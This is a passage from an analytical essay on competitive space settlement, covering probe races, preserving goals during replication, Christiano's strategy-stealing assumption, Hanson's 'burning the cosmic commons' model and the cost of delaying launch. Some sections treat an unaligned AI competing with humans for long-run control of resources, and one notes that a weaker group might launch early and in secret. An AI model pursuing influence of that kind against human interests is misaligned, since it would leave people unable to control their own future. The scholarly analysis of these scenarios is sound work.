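Such a short lead might not decide who gets what. Shulman lists sources of noise that would outweigh it, including uneven distances between stars, meteorite impacts and radiation from supernovae. Dust alone could matter a good deal. Suppose both sides follow the 2013 plan and send 40 probes at 0.99c to each galaxy. A probe bound for the farthest galaxies has about one chance in 31 of arriving, so the faster side would fail to reach 27% of those galaxies. The slower side would take about a fifth of them. Its share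 of all galaxies would be only about 7%, because far fewer probes are lost on the way to nearer ones. The faster side could reduce that share by sending more probes.

The slower side's share also depends on whether the first probe to reach a galaxy secures all its stars. If it did, a ten-day lead would be enough to take the whole galaxy. But a large galaxy has billions of stars, and a probe begins at only one of them. If the second probe landed at a different star, the two sides would be neighbours again, and the ten-day lead would shift the border between them by only about five light days. The faster side could prevent this by sending a probe to every star from the start, or by destroying the second probe before it had built anything.

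### Keeping the instructions intact

Living things evolve because copying introduces errors and some of those errors help their carriers spread. If probes changed this way, Eudaimonians might gradually turn into Locusts. Shulman expects computers to resist such changes much better than animals do, because they can compare redundant copies of their data and use error-correcting codes.

To illustrate how strong this protection could be, suppose the instructions fill a gigabyte, which is a billionth of an exabyte, and each bit has one chance in 10 billion of flipping on any given day. The probe compares its copies daily and restores whatever value most of them hold. With three copies, nearly 900 errors would get through in 10 billion years. With five, there would be about three chances in 10 million of even one error. With seven, a fleet of 165 billion probes would probably have no errors, and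 the instructions would still weigh only about 20 nanograms. However, the assumed error rate is arbitrary, and the method fails if one burst of radiation damages most of the copies at once.

A mutation would also have little time to spread. An expander that stopped every 330 million light years would make about 50 stops before reaching the edge of the affectable universe. If a strain that was faster by one part in a trillion appeared halfway there, it would be less than a hundredth of a light year ahead by the edge. A strain that kept taking territory after the others had turned to promoting welfare would be a more serious problem, because it might attack its neighbours.

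Error correction protects files, so it works best if an AI keeps its goals in a file. If the goals are spread through everything the AI has learned, new experience might change them without damaging any data. An expander could deal with this by restarting each settlement from the original copy, but the settlement would then have to relearn whatever its predecessors had discovered. It would have some time to do this. With stops 330 million light years apart, an extra ten weeks at each would slow the frontier by about six parts in 10 billion, which is the limit for neighbours 10 light years apart.

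### Objections from Shulman's readers

One commenter under the post asked who would build Eudaimonian probes, since the happiness would arise billions of light years away and bring the builders nothing, and a probe that only reproduced would be easier to make. Shulman answered that the first launches would need a huge mobilisation of resources, and that Locust probes are not an exciting cause. Probes with a further purpose, he argued, could offer their backers defence, information and, from nearby stars, resources. The commenter doubted that shipping matter between stars would be worthwhile. Shulman thought that within the galaxy, a civilisation could send back a mass like Jupiter's along slow orbits over many millions of years and burn only a moderate part of it.

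Armstrong and Sandberg's numbers make his point about mobilisation look weak. Once the Mercury swarm exists, launching one antimatter probe at 0.99c takes about 50 billionths of a second of the swarm's power. *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations* argues that a civilisation stays at home only if all its members agree to, so a single decision to launch is enough to start an expansion. A small faction could therefore send Locusts without mobilising anyone else, unless somebody controlled access to the launchers.

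The commenter also worried that, if the probes' control software is sentient, every probe that runs out of energy might feel something like starvation. Shulman replied that probes consist mostly of engines, fuel and shielding, with little room for computation, and the commenter agreed that they would spend most of the journey on standby. A 5-kilogram probe for each of the 10²² stars within reach would add up to about three parts in 10³⁰ of the stars' mass. The commenter pointed out that the software running industry at each destination could be much larger. Shulman thought that even if this software suffered as badly as possible, happy lives would outweigh the suffering because far more resources would go to them. The commenter ended up somewhat more optimistic, but a civilisation that cared more about preventing suffering than about creating happiness might not accept the trade.

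The same reader argued that none of this would help if settlers had to use all their resources for defence. Shulman's reply relied mainly on the great distances between stars. He also said that settlers who couldn't hold a system for trillions of years could at least use up its resources quickly on computation. But if Sandberg is right about how much value is lost by using resources too early, Eudaimonians who did this could win half the universe and still get only a tiny part of its potential value.

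### The strategy-stealing assumption

Shulman's argument is a special case of a broader claim by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano argued that natural selection among capable planners would favour patience rather than selfishness. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people and someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself both have reason to survive and gather resources first. Selection has favoured selfishness in the past, he suggested, because animals don't plan backwards from distant goals and parents pass on their values very imperfectly. Neither reason would apply to machines that planned well and copied their goals exactly.

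Christiano (2019) stated the claim more precisely in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He supposed that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that wins a similar amount of flexible influence, meaning power they can later use for whatever they decide they want. The name comes from a game theory proof that the second player can't have a guaranteed win in some symmetric games where an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy to win.

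In comments on the essay, Wei Dai pointed out that having as much influence as a rival does not guarantee a good result. People make mistakes about what they want, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that pursues its own goals with full skill. He also saw a tension between letting humans correct an AI and letting it use strategies too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that users could ask an aligned AI to gain influence for them and leave them in control, rather than give it narrow orders. It could then judge which resources were useful as well as any unaligned AI could.

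Christiano and Wei Dai also disagreed about what happens if people care little about the distant future. In his essay, Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage for unaligned AIs that care about it more. Wei Dai thought that even a one-time advantage could lose much of the universe's potential value. Space settlement supports his concern, because the first few launches may decide who owns whole galaxies and leave nobody a second chance to compete for them.

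### Where copying a rival might fail

Carlsmith suspects that the assumption fails in important ways. The example that worries him most is burning resources for speed, but he also lists other ways in which an agent's values could reduce its power. Most of these would affect when the agent launched or how much it ended up with, but not the speed of its frontier.

Moral constraints are one example. An agent that refuses to lie, cheat or steal loses nothing by this while crossing empty space, because nobody else is there. Before launch, it could lose a lot if a rival stole its factories or broke a treaty on launch dates. It could also end up with a smaller share of space if it kept to agreed borders and its neighbours didn't.

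Carlsmith also worries that the most competitive strategy might involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. A regime that treated its people harshly might build its industry sooner and launch earlier. He thinks the recent success of liberal societies is weak evidence against this, because it covers only about a century. Avoiding cruelty would reduce frontier speed only if the fastest probes needed something cruel. Suppose a controller that couldn't suffer weighed one gram more than one that could. With launch energy fixed, a 30-gram replicator at 0.99c would be about 0.06% slower, enough to lose most of its territory to a neighbour 10 light years away. If the expander used more energy to keep the same speed, the 2.3-hour launch would take less than five minutes longer.

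The need to protect vulnerable humans would mainly affect when the probes launch. Humans need few resources, since the Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but keeping them safe while machines dismantle a nearby planet could slow the work. A rival could also threaten them to force concessions. After the probes had left, such threats would have little effect on the expansion unless the settlers were waiting for orders from home.

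Persuasion could matter both before launch and after arrival. If one set of values is easier to spread than another, its supporters may gain control of the launchers, or win over neighbouring settlements later. Very distant settlements would be too far away for any argument to reach. An agent that doesn't mind its values drifting could save the resources needed to prevent it. The saving would be small if goals can be stored in a file, because a Locust also has to protect its maps and designs from errors.

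A commenter on Carlsmith's talk raised vacuum decay as a danger that could reduce everyone's share at once. In this hypothetical process, empty space changes to a lower-energy state, and the change spreads at nearly the speed of light, destroying everything it reaches. If an agent with few resources could trigger it, those who cared about the future would have to police every settlement.

Threats of mutual destruction also put some agents at a disadvantage in bargaining. Suppose a war gives each side a 40% chance of winning and leaves a 20% chance that nothing survives. A side that sees no value in its rival's victory would rather fight than surrender, but a side that thinks its rival's victory would be more than two-thirds as good as its own would rather surrender. Copying the rival's strategy wouldn't help the second side, because it has more to lose if nothing survives.

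Carlsmith concedes that choosing the rival's values to suit the argument is "a little cheat-sy", since a badly motivated AI may have some of the same handicaps as a well-motivated one. Good values would probably be a disadvantage against some possible rivals, but such a rival matters only if somebody builds it or competition produces it.

His list also includes agents that get ahead because they are less reflective or cautious, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. The same commenter thought that a race to launch probes would particularly disadvantage people who wanted more time to reflect. Reflection delays the launch but doesn't slow the probes. An expander could avoid much of the delay by sending probes that wait for orders, although it would first need enough time to make sure they would obey.

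## Does competition reward those who burn resources to expand?

Shulman's Eudaimonians keep up with the Locusts because each of their colonies supports expansion for a while, then turns to welfare with most of its matter left. But if, under competition, the side that uses more of its captured matter to expand also wins more territory, a patient side must either burn its own matter or lose territory. Hanson (1998) named this outcome in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* and tried to work out how colonists would behave after a very long race.

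### Oases and seeds

Hanson treats space as almost empty, with occasional "oases" such as stars. A probe, which he calls a seed, lands at an oasis and builds industry there, and the new colony later launches its own seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so the first to land keeps it. He also assumes that technology has stopped improving, and that colonists have different goals and each colony is free to pursue its own.

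A colony decides how long to stay before launching, how many seeds to send, how far and how fast they should fly, and how much to spend on making them hard to destroy. At the front, where every oasis ahead is empty, the expected number of new colonies it founds is

G = R(s) / [C(v, h) × A(x, v, h)]

R(s) is the stock of resources a colony has built up after staying for a time s. C is the amount of resources needed for one seed with speed v and hardness h, and A is the number of such seeds the colony must send for one to survive a flight of length x. A generation lasts for the stay plus the flight, s + x/v, so the frontier advances at a speed of x/(s + x/v).

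Suppose colonies at the front each founded two new colonies on average. Some could accept slower growth in numbers in return for speed, by launching seeds a little sooner or aiming them a little farther. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new front. Hanson concludes that this continues until only one of the seeds each colony launches survives, on average, to found another colony, which leaves no growth to trade for speed. This can happen even if nobody at the front cares about winning, because colonists who spend time or matter on other things fall behind.

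A made-up example shows how a colony would choose its launch date. Suppose 63% of the remaining seeds fail in every 10 light years of flight, so that on average one in a thousand survives to 69 light years and one in a million to 138. Seeds fly at almost the speed of light, and a colony needs 40 years to get started. It can launch a thousand seeds 100 years after that, or a million after 200 years. Then the easy resources run out, and after 300 years it can launch only ten million. Launching at 100, 200 or 300 years moves the frontier at 0.33c, 0.37c or 0.32c, respectively. The best of these dates is 200 years, when growth begins to slow. Hanson proves that leading colonies never launch before growth begins to slow if the risk per light year is constant.

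Sturdier seeds are a big advantage in this race. If only one seed in a trillion survives a trip, halving the rate of damage raises the odds to one in a million. A leading colony would therefore trade a trillion plain seeds for a million that are twice as sturdy, and trade those for a thousand that are twice as sturdy again.

### What the front leaves behind

Nearly all settled space eventually lies far behind the front, so most of the total value depends on what happens there. Hanson assumes that colonists who drop back still want to be in front, as their ancestors did. They find that others have taken the best oases, so they stay longer at each stop and use poorer ones. Colonists still at an oasis after its main launch are also eager to leave. He compares the process to a wildfire, which turns the kindling to ash and moves on, leaving the thick trunks mostly untouched.

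How much the race wastes depends on which resources the colonists use. In Hanson's model they ignore any resource that takes too long to yield a return, and he suggests that this could include most starlight and the mass of the stars themselves. If so, the first wave might burn asteroids and planets but leave nearly all the matter in a galaxy. A slower wave of colonists with other aims could then take what was left. Hanson calculates that a second wave moving at 79% of the first one's speed would reach about half as much space, so one that was only slightly slower would reach nearly as much space as the first. He calls these slower waves perhaps the most serious omission from his analysis.

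Ten years later, Hanson's *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* applied the model to human descendants a million years from now. Life at the front is hard because nobody who spends much on luxuries can stay there. Colonists who have fallen slightly behind prefer a chance of going much faster, with a matching risk of going much slower, to a safe middle speed, because only luck can bring them back to the front. Some might form cooperative "threads" from settled space to the front, whose members avoid aiming seeds at the same oasis.

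The later work also changes what happens behind the front. If launches don't quite exhaust every colony, and a few colonists give up the race and stay, they could redevelop their own oasis and then resettle the empty ones around it. A region that the 1998 model left nearly dead would then fill up again. Staying is only a slight disadvantage, so competition selects only weakly against it, and Hanson expects the habits of those who stay to be somewhat arbitrary. Each type of colonist's share of the region depends on how much of the front its ancestors held and how often they left settlers behind. This comes close to the Eudaimonian plan, and it also requires keeping a share of the front.

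Hanson gave at least a 5% chance that his assumptions would fit at least 5% of our descendants. One assumption is that no seed can quickly and reliably cross a million light years in a single trip. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes would cross thousands of times that distance. Their settlers would need only two or three generations to reach almost everything, so natural selection would have very little opportunity to act.

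### Why nobody can buy off a locust

Carlsmith distinguishes a race that all participants regret from one that some participant enjoys. A utilitarian and a paperclip maximiser might each burn galaxies only because the other does. Both would gain from an agreement to slow down, and he is fairly hopeful that advanced agents could ensure that such agreements are kept. A locust enjoys the race and would burn the galaxies whatever its rivals did. They could offer it only matter in exchange for restraint, and it would burn that matter too.

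A rival could copy the locust's spending, but it would then destroy what it was competing for. Carlsmith therefore counts locusts as a failure of the strategy-stealing assumption. Christiano credits Jessica Taylor with the reasoning behind it. Suppose humans hold 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI holds 1%. If the humans divide into 99 groups, each as good as the AI at gaining influence, then by symmetry they should end up with 99% of the influence. This works if the total is fixed, but if the groups can burn resources to take territory from one another, they may still get 99% of a much smaller total.

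Carlsmith also sees a steady pressure that could produce locusts even if nobody intends to build them. Agents that begin to value growth for its own sake gain an edge over those that value it as a means, so such agents become more common. Hanson's selection effect works the same way, and both take many generations.

### A disagreement about how much would burn

In an online discussion in 2026, Wei Dai used Hanson's work to argue that settling space is closer to a tragedy of the commons than to a division of a fixed prize, because an expander can take more by burning more resources. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, doubted this because a very small fraction of an expander's resources would be enough to launch an enormous number of probes at close to top speed. He guessed that burning more would gain little even if nobody negotiated, but said he wasn't very confident and hadn't studied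 the matter closely.

Another participant, who shared Greenblatt's guess, argued that turning captured matter into speed takes time. Most matter lies between the starting point and the far edge of reachable space. By the time colonists there have stopped and built up industry, the frontier may be too far ahead for them to help.

Wei Dai accepted that extra speed soon stops being worth much, but thought that extra ships could still win territory. He also questioned whether anyone could settle the far edge directly. If a probe can travel only about ten times the distance between neighbouring galaxies, and a colony can quickly turn a star into energy, colonies in the middle would always have new targets within range and a reason to burn their resources to get there first.

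A fourth participant, apparently Toby Ord, once thought Hanson was probably right that an uncoordinated race would waste most of a galaxy's resources, but he lowered his credence to about 30% after looking into it. He pointed out that Hanson never estimates the fraction lost, and neither the 1998 paper nor the 2008 chapter contains such a figure. Both are compatible with a loss of less than a millionth, which could happen if racers burned only the starlight that reached them during the race. He also thought that probes could reach every star in a galaxy in one or two hops, too few for locust-like habits to evolve, though he was less sure about travel between galaxies. He left open whether sending ever more spacecraft could still make the race wasteful, and saw no strong argument either way.

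### A contest for one galaxy

To show why he expected heavy losses, Wei Dai described a simple game. Two sides each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second. Each chooses how much of its stock to burn, and the second galaxy is split in proportion to what they spend. If one side burns a and the other burns b, the first finishes with

½ − a + a/(a + b)

measured in galaxies. Burning slightly more costs the first side one unit of matter per unit burned and gains it b/(a + b)² units of the new galaxy. It stops when these are equal. If both sides do the same sum, each burns a quarter of a galaxy, which is half its stock. They split the second galaxy evenly and finish with 0.75 each. A truce would have left each of them with a whole galaxy's worth, so the fight has destroyed a quarter of all the matter.

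The following results extend Wei Dai's example and do not come from the discussion. Suppose one side is a locust that burns its whole stock. The patient side's best reply is to burn 0.21 of a galaxy. The locust then takes 71% of the second galaxy and the patient side takes 29%, finishing with a total of 0.59 of a galaxy. If the patient side burned everything too, it would win half of the second galaxy but finish with only 0.5.

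A patient side's disadvantage against a locust depends on how large the prize is compared with the two sides' combined stock. When the prize is at least twice that stock, the patient side also does best to burn everything, so it gets the same share as the locust.

| Size of prize, as a multiple of combined stock | Share of all matter burned, two patient sides | Locust's share of the prize against a patient side | Share of all matter burned, with one locust |
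|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 100% | 33% |
| 1 | 25% | 71% | 35% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| 10 | 9% | 50% | 9% |
| 100 | 1% | 50% | 1% |

If the prize is no more than half the two sides' combined stock, the patient side does best by giving up the prize entirely. If the prize is very large, both sides burn all they have, but that is so little compared with what they win that the loss hardly matters.

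Waste increases with the number of competitors. If the prize is no larger than the competitors' combined stock, two equal sides together burn resources worth half the prize, ten burn 90% of its value, and a hundred burn 99%. If Taylor's 99 human groups competed separately, they would still win 99% of the territory, but they would burn nearly as much matter as they won. They would do much better by acting as one group.

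The game also assumes that doubling the resources a side burns doubles its odds of winning each piece of territory. A more general version divides the prize in proportion to aʳ and bʳ, where a and b are the amounts the two sides burn and r measures how much burning more helps. Greenblatt and Wei Dai in effect disagree about the size of r. Two patient sides with enough stock together burn an amount equal to r/2 of the prize. At r = 0.1, doubling the amount burned improves a side's odds by only 7%, and the two sides burn 5% of the prize instead of half. In the one-galaxy contest at the same r, a locust that burned everything would take 57% of the new galaxy, and the patient side would burn only about a twentieth of its stock.

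### When another galaxy is always ahead

Wei Dai's game has one round, but a real expansion might have many. In Armstrong and Sandberg's direct plan, two rivals with a solar system each would compete for about 10²² stars. Even if they burned both systems, they would lose only two parts in 10²² of the total. The settlers of a large galaxy would then face a similar contest, with a few captured stars to burn and billions of empty ones still to win.

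Short hops change this result. Suppose two patient rivals cross the reachable universe in 50 stops, with their colonies mixed together along the whole frontier. At the first two stops, the prize is so large that they burn everything they hold. From then on, they burn matter equal to half of each new shell of galaxies, even though the last shell adds only 6% to the volume behind it. By the end, they have burned half of all the matter within reach. They lose this much because they fight over each shell separately, and the growing stock behind the frontier doesn't reduce the loss.

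Rivals with separate territories would burn much less. If each held one half of the sphere and could reach only one stop ahead, they would compete only for galaxies within one stop of the border. Those galaxies make up 3% of the volume, so burning half their value would waste about 1.5% of the total. Equal rivals from neighbouring stars might end up with such a border, but rivals from the same star are more likely to be mixed together, because neither starts closer to any target.

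A locust does better when there are many rounds. On a flat frontier, every new shell is the same size. Suppose that a locust and a patient side have each won half of the latest shell. The locust burns everything it wins to compete for the next shell, while the patient side decides how much to burn for each shell separately. The locust then takes 71% of the next shell, 84% of the one after and 92% of the one after that. Planning ahead barely helps the patient side. No matter how much it burns or when, its total gain from all later shells, minus what it burns to win them, cannot exceed a fifth of one shell.

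On a growing sphere, the early shells are small, so the patient side can do better by outspending the locust there and leaving it very little to burn when the large shells come into range. To do this, the patient side would have to recognise a locust early, save enough stock to outspend it, and spend far more in the early rounds than those shells were worth by themselves.

Shulman also argued that the burning would probably decline as the reachable universe fills up, because each captured galaxy has fewer descendants to supply and the last colonies have nothing left to race for. Eudaimonians would have no reason to burn those last colonies, and could cut back on wasteful attempts to gain speed well before then. Locusts behind the frontier might still dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes and send forward information that would help the frontier travel a trillionth faster. The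 share of resources spared in the last colonies depends on the number of stops. With 50 stops, the last shell holds about 6% of the total volume, while in the direct plan it holds almost every galaxy.

### Extra probes as lottery tickets

Travelling fast uses little of the matter within reach, but Sandberg notes that an expander could use any amount of it on extra probes. He sees two situations in which huge fleets make sense. In one, dust destroys nearly every probe, so an expander has to send a great many for one to get through. In the other, both sides have reached the speed limit, so neither can design a probe that is sure to arrive first. Each extra probe is then a "lottery ticket" that might arrive slightly earlier than the others or survive when they fail.

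He gives the weaker side's chance of winning as R₁/R₂, the ratio of the two sides' resources. This makes sense as odds, because as a probability it would make two equal sides both certain to win. Each side then wins in proportion to the tickets it can buy, which is the rule in Wei Dai's game. A rich side could also secure the most accessible targets and leave its rival to gamble on the rest.

Losses on the way justify only a limited number of extra probes. In the 2013 plan, 40 probes set out for each galaxy at 0.99c, but none reaches about 27% of the most distant galaxies. With 120 probes per galaxy, the share missed would fall to 2%. With 400, it would be about two in a million, and powering the launch would take 23 hours instead of 2.3. Beyond that, more probes would help only by improving the odds of arriving first.

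Sending extra ships to improve the odds of arriving first matters for fewer galaxies when the rivals start far apart. Suppose two sides start 10 light years apart, their frontiers move at the same speed, and their arrival times vary by about a year. For roughly 90% of distant galaxies, one side's trip is more than a year shorter, so extra ships would mostly affect the other 10%. If the rivals start from the same star, chance decides who reaches each galaxy first, so extra ships could matter everywhere. If settlers could attack one another, the fight would also continue after the first landing, and both sides could use almost unlimited numbers of ships.

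Sandberg's calculations do not support the view that settling space must waste significant resources, but he warns against assuming that every kind of settlement is safe. Settlers lose the ability to enforce agreements across great distances. If they lose contact with one another before setting good ground rules, he thinks there could be major waste, including from some settlers using up resources long before those resources would yield the most.

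### How fast could a star burn?

A racer can burn a star's matter only if it can get at that matter before the frontier has moved on. Starlight alone would make little difference. The Sun takes about 15 million years to radiate a millionth of its mass as light. A colony near home could help a frontier moving at 0.99c for at most about 165 million years. Any energy or information it sent after that would arrive too late to help even at the far edge. If the colony devoted all its starlight to this, it would use about one part in 90,000 of the star's mass, or 1.7% of the light a star like the Sun gives off in 10 billion years.

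Racers would burn planets sooner than stars. Armstrong and Sandberg's machines take Mercury apart in 31 years, but all the planets together have only about 0.13% of the Sun's mass. If racers could use planets quickly but stars only slowly, burning every planet would still leave more than 99.8% of each system's matter for later arrivals. Hanson's wildfire would then destroy very little, provided the first wave left no one behind to defend the stars.

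Dismantling the star takes much longer if its own light is the only source of power. Pulling the Sun apart against its own gravity would take all its light for roughly 25 million years. If colonies waited that long at stops 330 million light years apart, a frontier moving at close to light speed would slow by about 7%, and even a locust would fall behind by doing it. Between stars 10 light years apart, the same wait would almost stop the expansion.

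Turning matter directly into energy would get around this. Converting about two millionths of the Sun's mass would release enough energy to take the rest apart. Wei Dai suggested using small black holes, which should slowly give off their mass as Hawking radiation. Smaller holes radiate faster, and by the standard formula a hole of a million tonnes would last less than 3,000 years. Using up the Sun this way would take about 2 × 10²¹ of these holes, and nobody knows whether any technology could make or feed them. If one could, a stop of a few thousand years would barely slow travel between galaxies, and racers could burn entire stars at every stop.

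Ships might also gather fuel without stopping, which would avoid the delay but waste most of what they collected. A ship moving at 0.99c would have to bring stationary matter up to its own speed. Even with a perfect photon rocket, it could keep only 7% of the collected mass, and the rest would go into exhaust and motion. Matter between galaxies is so sparse that a scoop with an area of one square kilometre would collect only about 4 tonnes of ordinary matter in a billion light years. These ships could therefore burn a large share of the universe only if they also consumed the galaxies they passed.

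## What does it cost to start later?

An expander can lose territory by leaving late as well as by flying slowly. An aligned superintelligence might delay its first probes to get the consent of the people whose future it is deciding, or to test the probes longer, since nobody can recall them after launch. It might also be unsure what the galaxies should be used for. How much it loses by waiting depends mostly on whether it has a rival, and on whether that rival has already left.

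### Waiting with nobody else in the race

A light signal sent a year later gets about one light year less far, measured on today's scale, so the radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about a light year every year. Volume is proportional to the cube of the radius R, so the fraction lost each year is about

3/R = 3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

or roughly 2 parts in 10 billion. Ord gives nearly the same figure, one part in 5 billion, which comes to about three galaxies a year. The fraction is almost the same for any probe faster than 2% of light speed, because a slower probe's range is a fixed share of light's range and shrinks along with it.

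Ord estimates that waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of the reachable galaxies out of reach. Losing 1% would take about 50 million years, and a delay of a billion years would lose about 20%. After roughly 150 billion years, only the 55 galaxies of the Local Group would remain within reach. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) rejects "a grand strategy of haste" because the relative loss each year is so small.

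A year of preparation therefore makes up for the delay if it raises the chance of success, or the quality of what the settlers build, by one part in 5 billion. Ord gives the same threshold for probe speed, but reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, so a smaller gain of one part in 16.5 billion would be enough.

These figures assume that dark energy behaves as the standard cosmological model predicts. If it instead grew denser as space expanded, it would eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms, and a civilisation that waited might run out of time.

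### The stars that burn in the meantime

Delay also wastes starlight. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimated how many lives that light could support. It assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains 10¹³ stars, and that computers powered by each star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. If simulating a human mind takes 10¹⁷ operations per second, the supercluster could support 10³⁸ people at once. If each person lived for a century, every second of delay would prevent about 10²⁹ lives. Even if each star supported only 10 billion biological humans, every second of delay would prevent more than 10¹³ lives.

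Bostrom nevertheless concluded that reducing existential risk, the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of potential, matters more than starting sooner. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a realistic delay of years or decades would lose little, while existential risk threatens the whole future. He argued that, for a utilitarian who wants as many good lives as possible, reducing this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Ord's figures support a similar conclusion, since waiting 50 million years would lose 1% of the reachable volume.

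The lost starlight matters even less if settlers can use matter as fuel. Ord notes that stars will radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas matter falling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. At the Sun's present rate, a star radiates about 7 parts in 100 trillion of its mass each year. The affectable universe shrinks by about 2,700 times that fraction each year.

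Both losses happen at a rate that a civilisation cannot control. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) explains why this matters. If humanity will end on a fixed date, reaching every stage of progress a year earlier adds a year at the highest quality of life. But if progress causes the end, that also comes a year earlier, and humanity only loses a year. By the same reasoning, a civilisation that would last a set time after launch loses little by launching later, apart from the galaxies that move out of reach.

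Waiting loses little only if it is safe. As *What is existential security?* points out, even a very low yearly risk makes catastrophe almost certain eventually if the risk never falls. At one chance in a million per year, a 10,000-year wait would carry a 1% risk of losing everything. That expected loss is more than 5,000 times the loss from the shrinking of the reachable universe over the same period. A lone civilisation should therefore keep waiting only while each extra year improves its prospects by more than that year's risk reduces them.

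People who care mainly about those already alive have more reason to hurry. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) notes that 170,000 people die every day and calculates how long such people should want to wait for safer AI. The best delay is usually under ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. But this calculation is about when to build a superintelligence, not when to launch probes. An aligned superintelligence could cure diseases on Earth before it launched any probes, so a late launch would do living people little harm unless they had a use for other galaxies.

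### Chasing a rival that has already left

Suppose a rival launches at speed v₁, and a second expander follows d years later at a higher speed v₂. Both are heading for a target at distance L. The follower arrives first if d + L/v₂ is less than L/v₁, which Sandberg rearranges as

L(1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d

with distance in light years and speeds as fractions of light speed. For fleets near light speed, the follower needs to be faster by a fraction of about d/L, which gives Sandberg's one part in a billion for a one-year delay over a billion light years.

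At 0.99c, that much extra speed would add little more than a millisecond to the 2.3-hour antimatter launch in Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, even allowing for the extra braking fuel.

However, no follower can exceed the speed of light, so some head starts are too long to make up. Setting v₂ to light speed in Sandberg's formula gives the longest head start a follower could make up. The table shows this limit for a target a billion light years away, ignoring cosmic expansion.

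| Speed of the first fleet | Longest head start a later fleet could overcome |
|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1 billion years |
| 0.8c | 250 million years |
| 0.99c | 10 million years |
| 0.9999c | 100,000 years |
| γ = 29,000 | 7 months |

A slow fleet that launches early is therefore easy to overtake on the way to a distant target, but not on the way to a nearby one. If a ship leaves at 0.5c for a star 4.2 light years away, a 0.99c ship must leave within about four years to arrive first. A group that launched early with poor engines could win the nearest stars but lose distant galaxies, unless it used resources harvested nearby to launch faster probes.

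Sandberg concludes that a group may do better to wait while its technology is still improving. If every competitor reasons this way, they might all wait until the technology matures, and then the one with the most resources wins. A weaker group therefore has a reason to launch early and in secret. Once everyone has reached the same speed limit, launching first becomes more tempting, because a group that starts late can't catch up.

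With equal speeds, a late starter's share depends on how far away its rival lives. Suppose their homes are D light years apart, both fleets travel at almost the speed of light, and whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it. A side that launches d years late wins only the targets that are closer to it by more than d light years. In static space, its share of distant territory is

½ × (1 − d/D)

as long as d is less than D. This is elementary geometry and does not come from Sandberg's paper. With a gap of 10 light years, a one-year delay leaves the late side with 45%, and a five-year delay leaves it with 25%. After ten years it gets nothing, because its rival's probes reach its home just as it is ready to launch. Against a rival in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, even a thousand-year delay would cost only 0.02% of the total.

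### Chasing a rival that is still growing

Before launch, industrial growth compounds, so a short delay can leave a large gap. If industry doubles every T years and one side is d years behind on the same growth path, the leader has

2^(d/T)

times as much industry until growth slows.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates the doubling time T from US government records of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017. He assumes that machines do all the work, the economy reinvests as much as it can, and there is no new technology. Output then doubles about once a year, or in well under two years if construction delays are included. With yearly doubling, a two-year head start means four times the production. Binder expects doubling to take closer to two years without fossil fuels, in which case the same head start would mean about twice the production.

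Industry in space might grow faster. One essay on space governance considers a Dyson swarm, a fleet of solar collectors like the Mercury swarm but made from asteroids. It estimates that the total collector area would be about 80 times larger after four years and about 150 times larger after five. If the leader began with $500 million, a rival starting four years later would need $40 billion to catch up. The essay estimates that a full swarm would take between 20 and 60 years, but describes this range as a subjective opinion.

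The two area figures imply that growth is already slowing. Area doubles about every seven or eight months over the first four years, but at the fifth year's rate, doubling takes 13 months. If growth continued at that slower rate, a rival following the same path four years behind would eventually face a leader with about 12 times its collector area instead of 80. The gap would narrow further as the leader ran out of sunlight or asteroids, provided the follower still had access to both. According to the essay, it might not, because the leader could place collectors closer to the Sun and shade its rival's, or use its extra energy to destroy them.

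The struggle for the long-term future may have three stages: control of the Earth through AI or self-replicating machines, control of the solar system through a Dyson swarm, and control of the galaxy through probes. By one rough estimate, the first stage has about 70% of the weight in deciding the outcome, the second about 30%, and the third almost none. Whoever controlled the Sun's energy could launch much faster probes than anyone else, or stop others from launching.

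One reader replied that rivals would start at almost the same time, because nobody with the necessary technology would choose to wait a year if a year's lead were decisive. This is a good reason to expect close races between groups that want to win, but it doesn't help an aligned system that delays on principle. The author also thought, with only about 20% confidence, that a company might hide the early stages behind ordinary asteroid mining. A sceptic answered that today's space industry is so far from self-replicating factories that any project to close the gap quickly would be too large to hide.

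Another reader suggested that growth on Earth would decide the contest before anyone needed the Sun's full output. Davidson (2025), in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world after AGI?*, examines how a leading country might come to control more than 99% of global output. The main route is superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the last. A country one year ahead of another has 2 times its output when output doubles every year, 4 times when it doubles every six months, and 16 times when it doubles every three months.

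Ord's energy figures suggest there is room for a lot of growth on Earth first. Humanity controls about 12 trillion watts, the Earth intercepts about 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, and the Sun emits about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. Using as much power as reaches the Earth would take 14 doublings, and using the Sun's whole output would take another 31. At one doubling a year, rivals could compete on Earth for about a decade before they had to get most of their power from space, although waste heat would become a problem sooner.

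### Why the same year can be trivial or decisive

If a superintelligence has no rival, a year's delay is tiny compared with the billions of years the journey takes. If it has a neighbour that expands at the same speed, the effect of a delay depends on how long it is relative to the distance between their starting points. During industrial growth, the effect depends on how long the delay is relative to the doubling time.

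| Delay | Reachable volume lost with no rival | Share kept against an equally fast neighbour 10 light years away | Rival's industrial lead, if output doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 parts in 10 billion | 45% | 2 to 1 |
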